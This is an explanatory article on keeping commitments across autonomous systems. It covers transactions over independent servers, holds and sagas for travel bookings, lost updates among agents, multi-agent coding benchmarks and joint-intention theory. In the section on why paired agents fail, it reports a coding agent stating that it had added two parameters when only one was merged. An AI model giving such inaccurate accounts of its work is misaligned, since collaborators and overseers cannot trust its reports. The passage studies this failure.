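The direct way to violate the servers' autonomy is to add a prepare operation to every server. The owners then lose some design autonomy, because they must change their software, and some execution autonomy whenever a server is waiting for a decision. In 1992, Breitbart and colleagues knew of only one major commercial database, Sybase, that offered users such an operation, and they noted that the problem returns if even one server lacks it. Many databases have since added one. The airline could probably get the software now, but it would still have to let outsiders decide how long its seats stay off sale.

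Breitbart, Silberschatz and Thompson designed a scheme that leaves the databases unchanged. A small program in front of each database keeps its own log of a transaction's changes and casts the database's vote in two-phase commit. If the database then aborts the transaction, the program resubmits the logged changes. But someone else may have changed the same data in between. According to *Global Committability in Multidatabase Systems* (Bukhres, Elmagarmid and colleagues, 1993), resubmitting works only if local customers and the federation's clients use different data. A hotel could arrange this by setting aside ten rooms for outside agents. It would keep its software, but its front desk couldn't sell those rooms to walk-in guests.

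Bukhres and colleagues instead run the aborted part again from the beginning, so that it reads the latest data. They show that this can also go wrong, using a transfer between two databases. Suppose account A holds £100 at one bank, account B holds £50 at another, and a client wants to move everything in A to B. The second bank commits B's new balance of £150, but the first bank aborts its part, so A still holds £100. Before the client's program tries again, somebody pays £20 into A. The program then sets A to zero, as planned, and the £20 disappears.

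They control the order in which the parts commit. Each part can commit only after every part whose data it uses. Here, the first bank must empty A before the second bank commits the payment into B. If the second bank aborts, the program can safely try again, because it already has the amount taken from A and can add it to whatever B holds now. No such order exists when the dependencies form a circle, as they would if the choice of flight depended on data from the hotel and the choice of room depended on data from the airline.

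Retrying also works only if each part will eventually succeed. That may be a reasonable assumption for a payment into an open account, but repeated requests to a full hotel won't produce a room.

### Reserving before buying

A reservation deals with the problem of the full hotel by securing the room before anyone buys anything. *Reservable transactions* (Elmagarmid, Jing and colleagues, 1992) proposes adding a reservation phase that ensures a transaction can commit without completely blocking the data it uses. Mullen developed a commit protocol on this principle that requires no changes to the local systems.

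Suppose the hotel has five free rooms on Thursday. Ana's agent could proceed as follows:

1. It asks the hotel's server for a hold. The server reduces the number of free rooms from five to four, records the hold under Ana's name and commits this small transaction at once.
2. It asks the airline's server for a hold on a seat in the same way.
3. If the airline's server refuses, the agent releases the room, and Ana has bought nothing.
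4. If both holds are in place, the agent confirms both. If either server aborts its confirmation, the agent sends it again, and the room or seat is still there.

The holds make the final step safe to retry. They also interfere less with other customers than locks would. If Ana's transaction locked the record of how many rooms were free, nobody else could book a room until it finished. With a hold, other guests can still book the remaining four. This works because the server can use the fact that the data describes interchangeable rooms, so it only has to keep one back.

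The hotel still gives up the right to sell the room while the hold lasts. If the hold never expires and Ana's agent disappears, the hotel loses the room for good, which is a smaller case of blocking. Hotels will therefore want a time limit, but that weakens the guarantee. Suppose both holds expire at 6:00. Ana's agent confirms the seat at 5:59, but its message reaches the hotel at 6:01, after the hotel has sold the room. A longer hold makes this less likely but stops the hotel from selling the room for longer. An agent can also reduce the risk by confirming early, but Ana may not have approved the trip by then.

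Ana's and Ben's agents would need four holds for the trip, two on seats and two on rooms. Neither agent should confirm anything until all four are in place. The holds give Ana time to decide without committing Ben to a day she might reject. However, agents that hold several options at once can block each other.

### Undoing and substituting

If the servers don't offer holds, Ana's agent can buy one part at a time and cancel the earlier purchases if a later one fails. In *A Multidatabase Transaction Model for InterBase*, Elmagarmid, Leu and colleagues (1990) call the cancelling step a compensating subtransaction and credit the idea to Jim Gray. A transaction that spans several servers is a saga if every part has a compensating subtransaction.

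Ana's agent books a hotel room for the trip, and the hotel's server commits the booking. The agent then asks the airline's server for a seat. If that server rejects the request, the agent cancels the room. Each server can commit or abort each request on its own, without waiting for the other.

The cancellation doesn't undo every effect of the booking. Ana may have to pay a fee, and while she had the last room, the hotel may have turned away another guest, who has since booked elsewhere. This can happen because compensation gives up isolation, the guarantee that other customers never see the results of an unfinished transaction. The cancellation is also a request to an autonomous server, so the method works only if the hotel can be relied on to accept it.

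Some actions, such as a cash machine handing out money, have no compensating step. Elmagarmid and colleagues therefore allow mixed transactions, in which cancellable parts may commit early and the others wait until the client decides to go ahead. If Ana's room is cancellable but her ticket is non-refundable, her agent should book the room first, get her approval and buy the ticket last. If it can't get a seat, it cancels the room. If it bought the ticket first and the hotel turned out to be full, Ana would have a ticket she couldn't use.

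This ordering works when only one purchase is irreversible. But suppose Ana and Ben fly with different airlines, and neither airline offers holds or refunds. Whoever buys first risks having a useless ticket. To reduce that risk, the agents should start with the purchase that is more likely to fail. Say Ana's purchase fails one time in ten and Ben's one time in a hundred, independently. If Ben buys first, the chance that he gets a ticket and Ana doesn't is 0.99 × 0.1, or about 10%. If Ana buys first, the chance that she gets a ticket and Ben doesn't is 0.9 × 0.01, or just under 1%.

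They can reduce the risk further by accepting substitutes. Elmagarmid and colleagues describe a travel agent that needs a flight, a car and a hotel room. It tries Northwest Airlines, then United if that fails. For the room, it tries the Sheraton, then the Hilton, then the Ramada. The client lists these alternatives in order of preference and defines which final combinations count as success. The client can also set a deadline after which the whole transaction is worthless, and specify when to try each part, since two banks in different time zones may never be open at the same time.

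When a client accepts alternatives instead of insisting on a particular result, no server has to give up any rights. The client may still fail if every option does. It also needs to choose alternatives carefully when somebody else depends on the result. Ana's agent can switch to another airline on Thursday without asking Ben's agent, but switching to Friday may ruin the trip even if Ana's booking succeeds.

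A client can combine these methods when the servers offer different kinds of support. For example, it can place the holds and make the cancellable bookings first, then buy the one item that it can neither hold nor cancel, and then confirm the holds. If the irreversible purchase fails, the client can release the holds and cancel the bookings. If it succeeds, only the confirmations remain, and the client can safely retry them until the holds expire.

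### Agents that call other companies' services

Agents built on language models often deal with servers of the most autonomous kind. When an agent calls a company's booking service, a single request typically runs the whole local transaction, and the reply arrives once the booking is final. Breitbart and colleagues called this a service interface in 1992 and gave networks of travel agencies as an example. The client can't use two-phase commit because it has no chance to act while the work is complete but not yet permanent. An agent that needs two such services therefore can't guarantee that either both succeed or neither does, unless the companies offer additional features such as holds or reliable cancellation.

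This limit holds however capable the client's model is, because it depends only on what the servers are free to do. A good model may choose flights that are unlikely to sell out, or think of a substitute that nobody had listed, but it can't guarantee that a hotel with the right to refuse a booking will accept it.

The result rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't mean that bookings will often fail. Most travellers would accept a one-in-ten-thousand chance that a hotel drops their booking, but a bank moving large sums might not accept the same failure rate. The result doesn't apply when an agent makes all its changes in one database, because the agent can put them in a single transaction and let the database undo them if something goes wrong.

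Compensation also requires an agent to remember what it has done. An agent that has booked a room and is trying to get a seat must remember to cancel the room if it can't get the seat, even if the agent crashes in the meantime. The programs that Breitbart, Silberschatz and Thompson put in front of each database handle this kind of problem by saving their logs to permanent storage before they vote. A language-model agent that keeps its list of bookings only in the text of a conversation can lose the list when the conversation ends, leaving the room booked.

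Sometimes an agent doesn't know whether there is anything to cancel. Suppose Ana's agent asks for a room and gets no reply. The hotel's server may never have received the request, or it may have made the booking and the reply got lost. If the agent asks again, Ana may end up with two rooms. One operation that Breitbart and colleagues list is an inquiry, which lets a client find out whether a transaction committed or aborted. The client can also number its requests, so that the server can recognise a repeat and ignore it. The hotel's server has to support these methods. If it supports neither, Ana's agent can ask again and risk booking two rooms, or not ask and risk leaving Ana without one.

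## How cooperating clients get in each other's way

Clients of the same server can spoil each other's plans even when the server works correctly. An agent usually reads some data, decides what to do and then writes a change, but another agent may change the same data between the read and the write. An ordinary database program completes this cycle in milliseconds, while an agent built on a language model may take minutes, so its plan is more likely to be out of date when it acts.

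### A lost update

Suppose the hotel lets trusted agents edit its booking records directly, instead of offering only a fixed "reserve a room" service. Room 12 is the last room available on Thursday, and both travel agents try to book it.

| Time | Ana's agent | Ben's agent | The hotel's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Reads the record | | Room 12: free |
| 10:01 | Asks Ana to approve | Reads the record | Room 12: free |
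| 10:04 | Gets approval and writes Ana's name | Is still comparing hotels | Room 12: Ana |
| 10:06 | Tells Ana she has a room | Writes Ben's name | Room 12: Ben |

Ben's agent has erased Ana's booking, and neither agent has received an error. Database researchers call this a lost update. Ben's agent is working toward a successful trip and would have tried another hotel if the record had shown Ana's booking, but it read the record three minutes too early.

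A reserve service would prevent this, because the server would check that the room is free and mark it as taken in a single step. But some changes can't be made in a single step, because an agent that reworks an itinerary or part of a program has to read a lot, think, and then replace what it read.

### Locks, leases and version checks

Three common methods prevent lost updates, and each costs the client something different.

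| Method | How it works | What the client gives up | What goes wrong when planning takes minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lock** | Only the holder can change the record until it releases the lock. | Time, because it may have to wait for the lock | A slow or forgetful holder keeps everyone else waiting. |
| **Lease** | The lock expires after a set period. | The freedom to take as long as it needs | The lease can run out in the middle of the plan. |
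| **Version check** | A write succeeds only if the record hasn't changed since the client read it. | Finished work, which it must redo if the write fails | A long plan may fail repeatedly. |

If Ana's agent had locked the record at 10:00, Ben's agent would have waited until 10:04, seen Ana's name and looked elsewhere. Short waits like this add up. If twenty agents each hold the same lock for five minutes while they plan, the last one can't start for 95 minutes. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, reported in January 2026 that waiting slowed its agents down when they used locks to claim tasks. Agents held locks for too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents did only as much work as two or three. Locks can also cause deadlock, which agents can avoid by always taking locks in an agreed order, such as hotel before airline.

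A lease deals with the forgotten lock, since the server frees the record when the time is up. But suppose Ana's agent has a two-minute lease and needs four minutes. Ben's agent takes over the record and books the room, and then Ana's agent, which hasn't noticed that its lease expired, overwrites his booking. To prevent this, the server can number the leases and refuse any write with an old number. This protects Ben's booking, though Ana's agent loses its work. Letting agents renew their leases helps slow ones finish, but it also lets an agent stuck in a loop hold a record indefinitely.

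With a version check, no agent has to wait for a lock, and no agent can fail to release one. Suppose both agents read version 7 of the hotel's record. Ana's write creates version 8, so the server rejects Ben's write, and his agent has to read the record again. The drawback is repeated work. If twenty agents start five-minute plans for the same record, one succeeds in each round and the others start again. They finish after 100 minutes, as they would with a lock, but make 210 plans instead of 20.

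The work required rises steeply with the length of the plan. If other clients change the relevant data at random, once every m minutes on average, a plan that takes t minutes is still valid at the end with probability e^(−t/m). The agent therefore needs e^(t/m) attempts on average. If the data changes every five minutes on average, a five-minute plan takes about 2.7 attempts, and a fifteen-minute plan takes about 20, or five hours of work.

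Agents also read far more than ordinary database programs do, which gives other clients more chances to invalidate their plans. The podcast episode *Don't Kill the Loser* (2026) contrasts a database transaction that looks up one row with an agent that searches a whole codebase. Cursor found version checks simpler and more robust than locks, though deeper problems remained. The database company Chroma likewise found, in its engineering account *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem*, that its built-in version checks were not enough on their own for jobs lasting several minutes.

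An agent can save work by checking only the facts its plan relies on. Ana's agent needs a free room on Thursday, so it doesn't have to start again if another guest books a different room. A language-model agent may also be able to read the change and adjust its plan. Both methods require the agent to identify every fact its plan relies on, and it could easily miss one.

### When everyone moves to the empty server

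Clients can also get in each other's way without touching the same record. Suppose 100 clients use two identical servers, A and B, and each wants the less busy one. An even split would suit everyone, and no client would gain by switching servers. This table shows the number of clients at server A in each round, starting from 60.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
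| **All clients respond to the last count** | 60 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| **A tenth of the busier server's clients move** | 60 | 54 | 49 | 54 | 48 | 54 | 48 | 53 | 48 | 53 | 48 | 53 |
| **The same, but the count is three rounds older** | 60 | 54 | 49 | 44 | 39 | 35 | 42 | 48 | 53 | 58 | 62 | 66 |

In the first row, all the clients go to the server that was less busy a moment ago, which makes it the busier one. Moving only a tenth of the clients at a time nearly removes the problem, but it returns when the clients use older counts. They keep leaving server A long after it has become the less busy one, because their counts still show it as busier.

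Huberman and Hogg (1988), in *The Behavior of Computational Ecologies*, analysed this kind of system mathematically. In their model, agents reconsider their choice at a rate α, and the share f of agents at a resource moves towards ρ, the share that would currently prefer it:

df/dt = α(ρ − f).

The agents' preferences depend on delayed and possibly inaccurate information about how busy each resource is. With long enough delays, the shares can oscillate or become chaotic. In a chaotic system, the loads never settle into a repeating pattern, and a tiny difference at the start can lead to a completely different history, so past loads are a poor guide to future ones. According to *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* (2013), later simulations agreed with the equation.

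Sending updates more often reduces the delay but gives the agents more to process. Varying the agents' strategies also helps, because they then don't all move at once. *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics* describes a procedure that brings a chaotic system to a stable point by making a nearly uniform population diverse. Many copies of one language model form a nearly uniform population, so they may be especially prone to these swings.

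### Coding agents on shared code

Programmers have long had to avoid lost updates, and many do so with Git, a version control system. Each programmer edits a separate copy of the code and later merges it with the others. Git combines changes to different parts of a file and reports a conflict if two people changed the same lines. AI agents now work this way in large numbers. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) cites a dataset of more than 456,000 changes that five coding agents proposed to shared projects.

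*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tests how well pairs of agents cooperate. Its 652 tasks are based on twelve open-source libraries, and each task has two features to add. The features are compatible, since one reference solution implements both, but in 77% of the tasks the separate reference solutions conflict. Each agent sees only its own feature and works on its own copy of the code, but the two can message each other at any time. A program then merges their changes, using a small model to resolve trivial conflicts, and runs the tests for both features.

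GPT-5 completed 315 tasks (48%) when one agent built both features, but only 183 (28%) when two agents built one each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 307 to 168. Across the five models tested, pairs completed 46% fewer tasks than single agents. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, the success rate also fell as more agents were added, from 68.6% with two to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

In a later version of the study, Khatua and colleagues found that pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under constraints where agents solved three in ten, so dividing the work doesn't in itself make these tasks too hard. Weak coding doesn't fully explain the agents' failures either, because the best models still failed about half the time on tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone.

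### Why the pairs fail

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause. In 26%, the agents failed to communicate, for example because one never answered the other's question about which design to use. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. One agent said it would add two parameters (inputs) to a function and later reported that it had added both, but the merged code contained only one. Its partner couldn't check the claim because it couldn't see the other agent's copy of the code.

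In the largest group, 42%, one agent clearly stated what it was doing and the other acted as if it weren't. In one exchange, the first agent warned the second that adding the first agent's section to the second's copy would cause a conflict. The second replied that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's part. The merge kept the second agent's version, which contained a mistake, and the tests failed. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that the agents' fluency often hid the failures, although Hao Zhu, one of the researchers, had expected agents that "speak English" to coordinate more closely.

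If these 50 runs are typical, about three-quarters of failures happen even though an agent has stated its plan or made a promise, so better messages alone would not prevent them.

### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in November 2026 on two kinds of task. In a complementary task, the agents' changes have to fit together, as when one agent writes a function that returns a list and the other writes code that uses the result. In a contradictory task, both agents need to change the same code in ways that clash, although a careful programmer could satisfy both requests. For example, one agent may have to make a sorting function ignore capitalization while the other makes it sort in descending order.

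The table gives the success rates for Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks.

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does both tasks | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents at once, aware but unable to communicate | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents at once, with free messaging | 20% | 63% |
| Two agents at once, with messages at set points | 22% | 71% |
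| Two agents at once, each told the other's task | 56% | 83% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |

With so few tasks, the small differences between the second and fifth rows could be due to chance. The drop from one agent to an unaware pair is much larger, and it also appeared in six combinations of open-weight models and coding tools. Their averages fell from 60% to 19% on contradictory tasks and from 72% to 53% on complementary ones.

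A rough comparison suggests that newer models coordinate better when their changes must fit together, but not when their changes clash. In CooperBench, GPT-5 pairs kept 58% of the single agent's success rate. In the study by Mediratta and colleagues, Opus 4.8 pairs with free messaging kept about 73% of that rate on complementary tasks but only 32% on contradictory ones. But the study chose contradictory tasks whose reference solutions fail when merged, so these tasks may be harder to coordinate than CooperBench's.

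Better coding ability alone is unlikely to close the gap. When Mediratta and colleagues let agents run the tests for their own contradictory task, each agent's change passed its own tests 98% of the time. The combined code passed both sets only 38% of the time, compared with 98% when a single agent had both tasks and both sets of tests.

### Whether more messages help

In CooperBench, messages made almost no difference to the final result. GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 27.9% of tasks with or without them. Messages reduced merge conflicts, and success with an ordinary merge alone rose from 13.9% to 20.4%, but the clean-up step fixed many of the same conflicts. The agents were good at agreeing on where each would edit but much worse at agreeing on what the code should do. In one task, two agents exchanged ten messages about which lines to change in a function that groups items. One then reported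 that the function would be case-sensitive by default, when it was supposed to ignore case, and the other didn't correct the mistake.

Opus 4.8 sent more relevant messages. Mediratta and colleagues found that 88% of conversations about contradictory tasks dealt with the code the agents shared. But the agents left about a third of the messages unread, and they read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit, because they mostly checked for messages at the start and end of their work.

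The agents reached a concrete agreement in 59% of the contradictory runs, but 61% of the runs with an agreement still produced a merge conflict. Sometimes neither agent had broken a promise. Both had written the agreed design into the same function with different variable names, so Git couldn't combine the two versions, or each had left the merging to the other.

Pairs did much better when each agent knew the other's task. When these pairs had contradictory tasks, in 85% of conversations they decided who would edit the disputed code. Runs in which they decided this succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the other runs. But Mediratta and colleagues also told these agents to solve both tasks together and gave them a command that waits for a reply, so the improvement may come partly from the instruction or the waiting.

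*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) studies changes that Git merges without a conflict but that don't work together. In its example, one agent speeds up a shop's program by keeping copies of prices, and makes the existing update function delete the old copy whenever a price changes. Another agent adds a bulk update that writes new prices straight to the database without deleting the old copies. If a bulk update lowers a price from 100 to 80, the program may go on showing 100. Each change passes its tests alone, and the agents edited different lines.

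Xia and colleagues built 36 tasks like this from real code and ran each three times. The combined changes failed in 105 of 108 runs. When the agent received a short, accurate description of the other change before starting, 89 of 108 runs succeeded. The researchers generated these descriptions from finished changes, but agents working at the same time can usually describe only their plans.

These failure rates don't show how often the problem occurs in practice. When Xia and colleagues had agents redo 417 pairs of real changes that developers had already reviewed and accepted, only one run in 834 failed this way. Reviewers may have removed such problems before accepting the changes, so the rate for unreviewed work is still unknown.

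Giving agents separate files doesn't reliably prevent conflicts either. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) examined 715 pairs of changes by coding agents. In 47.3% of the pairs that Git couldn't merge, the agents had edited entirely different files. Each agent's copy of the repository also carries the history of the version it started from, and that history can conflict with another agent's copy.

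### Taking turns

The simplest remedy in these tests was to let one agent finish before the other started. This raised Opus 4.8's success rate on contradictory tasks from 16% to 54% with about the same amount of computation. Like a lock on the whole codebase, it makes every other agent wait, which is practical with two agents but would not be in a company with hundreds.

Lost updates can still happen when agents take turns, because the second agent can erase the first one's work. Mediratta and colleagues found that this happened in 23% of hand-offs on contradictory tasks. When it did, the first agent's task passed its tests 37% of the time, compared with 73% otherwise. Showing the second agent the history of earlier edits raised the rate of overwriting across both kinds of task from 15% to 30% of hand-offs. In the transcripts, agents that saw the history appeared to judge the other agent's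 edits against their own task, treat them as failed attempts and replace them. Without the history, agents sometimes treated the same code as an existing part of the program and built on it.

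## Commitments inside a team and the rules for dropping them

Announcing a plan helps other agents only if they can rely on it. The coding agents that Khatua and colleagues studied often failed to do what they had promised. But keeping every promise whatever happens would be no better. If Ben falls ill on Wednesday night, his agent shouldn't send him to the airport on Thursday just because it agreed to. Ana's agent needs Ben's agent to keep to Thursday while the trip still makes sense, and to tell it promptly when it doesn't. Researchers in the 1990s tried to define these requirements exactly.

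### Why agents settle on a plan

Agents don't have time to reweigh all their options at every moment, and the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that this is one reason they form intentions. As Jennings summarises the account, Ana's agent must at some point stop comparing days and settle on Thursday, or it will never book anything. Once it has settled, both it and Ben's agent can plan the rest of the trip around Thursday. The intention also gives Ana's agent a problem to solve, which is finding a flight and a room for that day. And it narrows the options worth considering, because the agent can reject anything that clashes with the Thursday trip, such as a dentist's appointment at home, without working out whether Ana would be better off keeping it.

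The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque based a formal theory on this account. A short review of their work, *Cohen and Levesque*, lists seven properties they wanted intentions to have. For example, an agent should be inclined to try again if it fails, and it need not intend every side effect it expects. Ana's agent may expect a ticket to use up her travel budget, but it doesn't intend that, so it has no reason to spend the rest if the ticket turns out to be cheap.

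### Persistent goals

The theory's basic unit is the persistent goal. In the version that Levesque, Cohen and Nunes give in *On Acting Together* (1990), an agent has a persistent goal p, held for a reason q, if it:

1. believes that p is not yet true,
2. wants p to become true, and
3. goes on wanting this until it believes that p is true, that p can never become true, or that q no longer holds.

Suppose p is "Ana has a room on Thursday" and q is "Ana is meeting Ben on Thursday". Her agent may stop looking when it believes that she has a room, that every hotel is full, or that the meeting is off. Until then it must keep looking, even if the search is slow. Because these conditions depend on the agent's beliefs, an agent with a faulty list of hotels may give up too early and still satisfy the definition.

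An intention is a persistent goal to have performed an action while believing throughout that one was performing it, so an accident can't fulfill it. If Ana won a free room in a prize draw, she would have her room, but her agent wouldn't have carried out its intention to book one.

### Joint persistent goals

The obvious way to extend the definition to a team is to treat the team as a single agent and replace each belief with a mutual belief, which is like common knowledge except that it may be false.

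Levesque and colleagues explain why this doesn't work. Suppose Ben's agent alone discovers that the trip is impossible. It can't keep pursuing a goal it believes is impossible, so the team no longer shares that goal. But the definition requires the team to keep the goal until its members mutually believe the trip is impossible, and they don't yet. A team could therefore satisfy the definition only if no member could ever make such a discovery before the others. Letting the team drop its goal whenever mutual belief lapses would be no better, because any doubt about a teammate would then end the agreement.

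Two drivers travelling together can lose each other even if both are considerate, because neither can be sure what the other's behaviour means. Suppose A is leading B home until B recognises the way. Both intend to do this, and each knows that the other does. If A takes an unexpected turn, B may conclude that A is lost and go off alone. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on.

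Levesque and colleagues solve this with a weaker state that they call a weak goal. An agent has p as a weak goal if one of these is true:

- It doesn't believe that p is true yet, and it wants p to become true.
- It believes that p is true, and it wants the team to mutually believe this.
- It believes that p can never become true, and it wants the team to mutually believe this.

Jennings's account of the theory adds the case where the agent finds that the reason for the goal has gone. A team then has a joint persistent goal p, for a reason q, if its members:

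1. mutually believe that p is not yet true,
2. mutually believe that each of them wants p to become true, and
3. go on mutually believing that each has p at least as a weak goal, until they mutually believe that p is true, that p can never become true, or that q no longer holds.

The third condition creates a duty to inform the team. When Ben's agent discovers that he can't travel, it stops trying to get him there, and strictly speaking the joint commitment is over. But the agent still has to make it mutually believed that he can't travel. Ana's agent can therefore assume that Ben's agent is either working towards the trip or trying to explain why it has stopped. Similarly, the driver who recognises the way home has to signal before leaving the convoy.

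Levesque and colleagues prove that each member of such a team also has p as an individual persistent goal, so it can't quit just because it suspects that another member has quit. Persisting can waste effort if the other member is about to report that the goal is impossible. They argue that doing so is still rational, because the project would collapse if everyone quit at the first doubt, and each member knows that the others must eventually tell it if its work is futile. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, describe this as accepting some overhead in return for protection against certain failures and misunderstandings.

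A team's commitment to a whole task differs from a set of separate commitments to its parts. Two people who agree to lift a piano haven't each agreed to lift one end alone, and Ana's agent may refuse to send her if it learns that Ben isn't coming. Members may also have to do more than their own parts. A member that has finished but sees its partner struggling has a reason to redo its part so that the whole succeeds. Jennings reports in *Coordination Techniques for Distributed Artificial Intelligence* that Bratman listed this kind of support as a feature of joint action, along with responding to each other and being committed to the activity. Jennings contrasts this with an orchestral musician who plays the right notes but also plans to make the visiting conductor look ridiculous. The musician intends to do one part of the performance but doesn't share the goal of performing the symphony.

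The theory assumes that a team can always reach mutual belief eventually. Halpern and Moses proved that messages can't guarantee this if they may get lost, so an agent may never finish carrying out its duty to inform. Levesque and colleagues suggest using the reason q to let agents drop the commitment, for example by giving it an expiry date. Ana's and Ben's agents could agree that theirs lapses at noon on Tuesday, which both can read from their clocks without another message. Levesque and colleagues also point out that there is no joint commitment if one party suspects the other's goals, even wrongly, because the mutual belief is missing. The theory therefore suits teams better than rivals. Their example is an international treaty, which usually depends on each side being able to verify what the other does.

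### Separating commitments from reconsideration policies

A persistent goal includes the conditions for dropping it. Jennings instead treats a commitment as a pledge and uses a separate policy, called a "convention", to specify when the agent should review the pledge and what it should do then. "Reconsideration policy" is a clearer name, because "convention" also means a regular way of acting that people follow because they expect others to, such as driving on the left.

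Commitments let agents predict what the others will do, and reconsideration policies let them respond when circumstances change. If the two are kept separate, a designer can change how stubborn an agent is without changing what it has promised. An agent could even keep pursuing a goal it believed impossible, which the definition of a persistent goal rules out.

A pledge to act also commits the resources that the action needs, so an agent shouldn't pledge two actions that need the same resources. Jennings adds that agents should describe their commitments in enough detail for others to plan around, but no more. Ben's agent needs to know that Ana will arrive on Thursday, but not which airline she will use. If her agent doesn't mention the airline, it can switch to another without affecting anyone's plans.

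The table summarises three of the policies that Jennings sets out.

| Policy | When an agent reviews its commitment | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited-Bandwidth** | The commitment is met, has become unattainable or has lost its motivation. | It drops the commitment. If the commitment was met, it informs all agents with related commitments. Otherwise it informs those with strongly related ones, and includes the weakly related ones only if the network isn't overloaded. |
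| **Minimum team policy** | A member's commitment changes, either to the shared objective or to pursuing it with this team. | That member informs all the others, and they check whether the joint commitment is still viable. |
| **Joint responsibility** | Any of the above applies to the shared objective, or the agreed plan won't work, can't be carried out or has been carried out wrongly. | The team drops the objective, or drops only the plan and looks for a new one. |

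Limited-Bandwidth reduces messaging by accounting for how strongly the agents depend on each other. An individual commitment can have any policy, including an empty one under which the agent never reviews anything. A joint commitment needs at least the minimum team policy, and Jennings considers this requirement the only difference between a team and a set of agents with closely related commitments. Even a member that still wants the objective must report a decision to pursue it alone, because it will no longer consider how its actions affect the others.

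The minimum policy doesn't require the members to agree on a plan, so agents with the same goal can still undo each other's work, as when Ana's and Ben's agents each switched to the other's preferred day. Joint responsibility therefore commits the team to an agreed plan as well as to the goal.

Jennings built joint responsibility into GRATE\*, a general program for cooperation, and applied it to managing the transport of electricity. He reported a high degree of coordination even in the most unpredictable situations. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) describes how GRATE\* forms a team. An organiser agent detects the need for joint action, sets up the team and makes sure each member commits. The work appears to have focused on a team of three agents, so it offers little evidence about how joint responsibility performs in large teams.

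### When Ben falls ill

Suppose both agents have committed to Thursday. Ana has approved the trip, and her agent has a hold on a seat but hasn't bought it. Ben's agent has booked his room and promised to pass on any good hotel prices it finds. On Wednesday evening, Ben writes in his diary that he is ill and can't travel for a week.

If Ben's agent had only an individual persistent goal, it would conclude that the goal was impossible, drop it and perhaps cancel his room. It would have no duty to tell anyone, and Ana would fly out alone.

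Ana's trip depends strongly on Ben's, so under the Limited-Bandwidth policy his agent tells hers that he isn't coming. If Ben's agent also stops looking for hotel prices, it reports that only if the network has spare capacity. Without Ben, Ana's commitment has lost its motivation, so her agent drops it and releases the seat. This avoids a wasted journey, but nothing in the policy prompts either agent to look for another day. The minimum team policy also has Ana's agent check whether the joint commitment is still viable, but it doesn't include a way to save it.

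Under joint responsibility, the result depends on what the agents recorded as the objective and what they recorded as the plan. If the objective is for Ana and Ben to meet, and Thursday is only part of the plan, the agents drop the plan and look for a day after Ben recovers. If they can't find a new plan, they try a different team. That makes no sense for two friends, but if Ana were travelling to sign a contract, one of Ben's colleagues might be able to take his place. The agents drop the objective only if this fails too. If they had recorded the objective as "meet on Thursday", Ben's illness would end the commitment at once. A designer should therefore put into the objective only what the people involved would refuse to change.

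None of these policies stops Ana's agent from buying the ticket in the minutes before the news arrives. A duty to inform makes such losses rarer but doesn't settle who pays for them. That question matters more when the agents belong to different owners and one can hold the other to its pledge.

### How often to reconsider

Reviewing a commitment takes time that an agent could spend on carrying it out. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, studied this trade-off in a simulated grid world where holes appear and vanish, and an agent scores by reaching them in time. A bold agent finishes its current plan before it reconsiders, while a cautious one reconsiders at every step. When the world changed slowly, bold agents did better because cautious ones spent time reviewing plans that were still good. Faster change favoured caution, and cautious agents could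 overtake bold ones if planning took little time. Jennings overstates the result by reporting that bold agents won in all cases, but adds that a more sophisticated policy becomes much more useful in a world that changes rapidly.

A simple calculation shows why both the rate of change and the time needed to think matter. Suppose each target is ten steps away and vanishes at random, after an average of 100 steps' time in a slowly changing world and 10 in a fast-changing one. The bold agent thinks once and then walks all ten steps, even if the target has gone. The cautious agent thinks before every step and picks a new target if the old one has gone. Thinking takes either a tenth as long as a step or as long as a full step. The table shows how many targets each agent reaches, on average, in the time it takes to walk 1,000 steps.

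| Agent | Slow world, cheap thinking | Fast world, cheap thinking | Slow world, expensive thinking | Fast world, expensive thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bold** | 89 | 36 | 81 | 30 |
| **Cautious** | 86 | 47 | 45 | 14 |
| **Bold, but hears at once if its target vanishes** | 94 | 57 | 86 | 50 |

The cautious agent wins only when the world changes fast and thinking takes little time. The agent in the last row does best in every column, because it neither keeps checking nor walks towards targets that have gone. Agents can gain this advantage by working in a team whose members have a duty to inform each other. Ana's agent doesn't have to ask every hour whether Ben is still coming if it can rely on Ben's agent to report a change.

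### When a message is worth sending

Reports are also a burden, one that grows with the size of the team. Tambe dealt with this in STEAM (a "Shell for TEAMwork"), a program that applies joint persistent goals to larger teams. STEAM grew out of work on simulated helicopter pilots for military training. The first pilots followed coordination plans written for particular situations and failed when something unexpected happened. In one exercise, a scout crashed into a hillside and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. In another, the commander flew home after a fight and left the others behind. Adding a special rule for each failure didn't prevent new failures.

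Tambe instead gave the pilots general rules for teamwork. The team's leader proposes each joint task, and the members confirm before anyone starts. A member that learns the task is finished, impossible or no longer relevant has to make this known to the team before ending it, so the commander could no longer leave without informing the others.

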